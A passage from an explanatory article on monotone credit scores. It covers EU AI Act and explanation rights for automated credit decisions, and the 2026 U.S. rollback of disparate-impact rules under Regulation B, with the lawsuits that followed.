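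Tan also let unemployment and house prices change how quickly the effect of past months fades and how much each bad month counts. For mortgages made in 2007–2009, this raised AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans from Fannie Mae and by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies. The guarantee still holds, because a borrower's payments don't determine the unemployment rate. But it applies only when histories are compared under the same economic conditions, so the same history can get a worse score in a recession.

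### The European Union

EU law has no general monotonicity requirement for credit scores. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It also classifies systems that decide school and university admissions or screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and allow for human oversight. A monotonicity constraint could form part of a developer's risk management.

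The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Whether they already bind a lender or a university depends on whether that change became law in time.

Rights to an explanation bear more directly on monotonicity. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. With Carla's original scorecard, a lender giving such an explanation could tell her that a third missed payment would have got her the loan.

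A 2023 directive on consumer credit adds a similar right. From November 20, 2026, member states must let consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

### Unequal approval rates

A monotone score can produce unequal approval rates if the groups' records differ. Suppose Carla's lender uses the merged scorecard and, in practice, rejects everyone with two or more missed payments and approves everyone else. If 15% of applicants in one group and 30% in another have that many missed payments, the lender approves 85% of the first group and 70% of the second, even though it ignores group membership.

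American law on such gaps changed in 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", or disparate impact test, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that excluded one group more often, unless the rule served a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory rule couldn't serve as well. A monotone score helps a lender show a business need, since it is easy to explain why missed payments count against an applicant, but it doesn't help show that there is no less discriminatory alternative. Another monotone score might be just as accurate and have a smaller gap, perhaps by including rent payments.

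In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. Section 1002.6 now prohibits neutral criteria only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never before said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorize disparate-impact claims, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

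The same rule limits how far a lender can deliberately favor a disadvantaged group. Regulation B lets lenders run special credit programs for people with a shared characteristic, but according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, that characteristic can no longer be race, color, national origin or sex. A lender can still add points to a 70-year-old applicant's score because of age.

The courts may reverse some of this. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, and no court seems to have ruled yet. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court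 held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. A CFPB rule can't overturn that decision.

State law can go further. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

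This argument has some merit if a state demands equal approval rates. A lender that must equalize them without considering race may favor proxies or penalize better records, as the group-blind models did in experiments by Cole and Williamson and by Lipton and colleagues. But the traditional effects test doesn't demand equal rates. A lender can compare several monotone scores of similar accuracy and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates, without considering any applicant's race when it decides on a loan.
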